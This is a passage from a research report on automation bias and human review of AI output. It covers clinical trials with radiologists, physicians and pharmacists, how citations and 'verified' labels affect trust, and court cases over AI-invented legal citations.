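Menu errors and masking errors have different causes, however. The doctor knew the right drug and it was on the menu, but the doctor misread the menu or clicked the wrong entry. A mask cannot make a right answer less likely if it is on the list. It typically causes a substitution when the drug the model was about to write is missing from the list. The menu studies are therefore good evidence that a valid entry can conceal a mistake, but they don't show how often constrained decoding causes one.

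The three studies also don't show that menus are worse than paper. None of them measured how often people picked the wrong line, and Alshahrani and colleagues cite research in which electronic prescribing reduced errors overall. Indication alerts, which compare a drug with the patient's diagnoses, can catch some of the errors that menus introduce.

### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

Reviewers see a model's answer before they decide, which exposes them to automation bias. The experiment closest to a closed vocabulary used BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for grading mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

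| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every wrong suggestion was a real category and would have passed a membership check. The radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they could have done a content check. The drop is probably larger than the harm done by the bad suggestions, because the good ones will have raised the scores in the middle column.

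Language models have a similar effect on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

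The physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If these scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only three, the loss on those three was about twice the overall loss. The averages also include the roughly 30% of participants who, according to NEJM Clinician, did not consult the chatbot.

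The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse the physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarizes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

Some results are much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists worked with a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations, a tenth of the model's errors, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is far below what the mammogram experiment would suggest, although the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong even without the model.

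*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations by testing whether software could distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. The software did little better than chance, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because copying would be just as hard to detect if the assessments mostly agreed with what doctors would have written anyway. Comparing all the notes together also reveals little about the few cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

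Experience helps, but how much is uncertain. In the mammogram experiment, experienced readers scored more than twice as high as inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a strong protective effect of training (odds ratio 0.09), but it included only 20 radiology residents. None of these trials tested medical coders or lawyers, so applying the results to billing codes and citations is an inference.

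### Pharmacists who work with a model

Prescription review is closer to this report's subject, because the pharmacist has to decide whether a real drug at a real dose fits the patient. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. One pharmacist reviewed each prescription unaided, and the other reviewed it with alerts from a small Qwen model that had the official leaflet for each drug. More senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate, mostly because the drug did not suit the diagnosis.

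| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught (of 62) | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions flagged (of 151) | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Minutes per prescription | 2.33 | – | 1.12 |

Working alone, the pharmacists missed 45% of the inappropriate prescriptions, far above the 5% error rate in the earlier deferral examples. With the model, they missed one. They also judged the alerts well, rejecting 10 of the 15 initially labelled false alarms. When the senior panel re-examined the five they had accepted, it found that three were real problems.

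The study could not test the most worrying kind of automation bias, though, because the model never missed an inappropriate prescription. The pharmacists raised no concerns about the 136 prescriptions that the model had passed. They were right each time, but they would have got the same result if they had stopped reading prescriptions that came without an alert, and the halved review time is consistent with that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend regular audits of prescriptions without alerts.

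*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used harder cases and a model that missed more. Six pharmacists looked for 91 errors in 40 case descriptions from 16 specialties. They found 61% with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% without it, but the differences between pharmacist, model and the two together were not statistically significant. With the model's help, the share of unsuitable dosages they found fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between places and that the model may not have had current guidelines. If that is why, the pharmacists did worst where the model was weakest and a hospital most needs them.

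### Whether to show the reviewer the model's answer

In the earlier example with 10,000 codes, 400 failed the membership check. Retrying them left 160 wrong, while a reviewer who worked from the notes alone left 20 wrong.

Suppose the reviewer sees the retried codes instead, leaves the right ones alone and corrects a share c of the 160 wrong ones. That leaves 160 × (1 − c) errors, so the reviewer has to correct 87.5% of the wrong codes to match the 20 errors left without suggestions. At 45.5%, the rate the most experienced radiologists managed, about 87 errors would remain.

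But suggestions save time. They cut the pharmacists' time by 52%, and if they cut the cost of a $5 review by as much, the hospital saves about $1,040 on 400 reviews and accepts 67 more errors. This is worthwhile only if each error costs less than about $16. The correction rate comes from mammograms and could be quite different for codes, so a hospital that uses Chow's rule should measure its reviewers' accuracy with the suggestion on the screen.

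A compromise is to have the reviewer decide first and see the model's answer afterwards. Reviewers can still abandon a correct first answer, as the dermatology study below shows. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Neither arrangement reliably beat the AI alone.

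### Why people override alerts

Automation bias makes people accept too much, but they also dismiss many warnings. Ong and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors overrode as many as 95% of medication safety alerts from older, rule-based software. The pharmacists who worked with the Qwen model overrode 11 of 77 alerts (14%), and ten of those overrides were correct.

Much of the difference may come from how often the alerts are right. The Qwen model flagged every inappropriate prescription and about 10% of the appropriate ones. Liu and colleagues calculated how its alerts would change if inappropriate prescriptions were rarer than in their sample, and the last row extends their calculation.

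| Prescriptions that are inappropriate | Alerts that are correct | Alerts a perfect reviewer would override |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 47% |
| 5% | 35% | 65% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |

A high override rate can therefore be appropriate when the alerts are poor. To find out whether it is, a hospital has to re-examine a sample of the overridden alerts, as Liu and colleagues did.

Habitually overriding warnings is still dangerous. Prescribers told Alshahrani and colleagues that they dismissed warnings without conscious judgement because there were so many. "You just keep clicking the warning off", one junior doctor said. Prescribers in the same study also said they had grown complacent because they expected the system to stop their errors. Where both happen, prescribers check their orders less carefully and also ignore the warnings meant to catch their mistakes.

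### Whether a valid entry or a "verified" label lowers scrutiny

Reviewers may look less closely at a code once they know it exists. A direct test would show reviewers the same wrong code with and without a sign that it had passed a lookup, and compare how often they caught it. None of the studies described here did this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that even direct studies of how consumers check made-up output from an organization's AI adviser remain rare.

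The closest evidence is about citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers.

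Overall the system helped. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones spoiled. The result that matters here comes from 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and the system was wrong:

| Physician's view of the passages | Decisions | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the system's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

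The passages were real, but they could not have proved a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can seem to prove an answer when it doesn't. These physicians had read the source and misjudged it, much as the models did when they accepted a legal citation to a page on the wrong subject.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A physician who already doubted the first answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. The study also had no version without citations, so it can't show that the citations caused the switching.

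In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment from March 2024 in which 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how far they trusted the answers. The answers came with no citations, one or five, assigned at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. They trusted answers with unrelated links less than those with relevant ones, and answers with five citations no more than those with one.

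Participants checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, and checking meant no more than holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. Those who checked trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. The experiment measured stated trust among members of the public with little at stake, so a coder paid to find errors may behave differently.

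The evidence on the word "verified" itself is weaker still. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course whose AI-written study materials carried a label saying that an expert had checked them. Based on the students' accounts, the study concludes that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. This was reasonable, because a tutor they knew had checked the materials. The study warns that such a label can stay in use after the checking has lapsed if the volume of material grows faster than the time available to check it, and recommends recording who checked what and when.

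If a coding system marks a code "verified" after checking only that it is on the list, the label is misleading from the first day, because nobody has compared the code with the patient's note. "In the October 2026 edition, not compared with the note" is clumsier but accurate. By planting known errors among ordinary cases, a hospital could easily test whether such wording makes reviewers more careful.

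### When nobody opened the case

People sometimes file AI output in court without checking it, even though they have a duty to. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the number of lawyers is much smaller.

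The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the first weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools and does not think the total is large, all things considered. The latest figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin says the database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. An invented case is also the easiest error for a judge to find, so the number of real cases cited for the wrong point could be steady or growing even as the count falls.

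Counts for Britain vary with the definition. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that his tracker, which covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

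Senior professionals do not always check their citations. A senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited an invented case to the High Court in London, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

A warning is not always enough either. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited fake cases in a federal court in Nevada and then cited more in their corrected brief. Brinsa reports that the lawyer who answered a complaint about false quotations by deleting the quotation marks chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff, but neither measure prevented the errors. The court sanctioned only the lawyer,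 who must pay $2,500 himself.

These cases include only failures, so they can't measure how well people review. They do show that many of the failures took no skill to prevent, because anyone who had searched for the citation in a free database would have found no match. Scholarly publishing has the same weakness on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues found that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of the references AI had made up.

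### Who has to answer for the output

Courts generally hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court removed the citations and the arguments built on them, referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

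Some courts now require citations to be verified. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one US state's rules that requires verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Verifying that an authority exists is a membership check, and verifying that it is accurately cited requires at least part of a content check.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers as well. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing an output. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. The Act counts AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not a tool that a lawyer uses to draft a brief. According to The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment delayed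 the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

A reviewer can be formally responsible for a document without having time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors.
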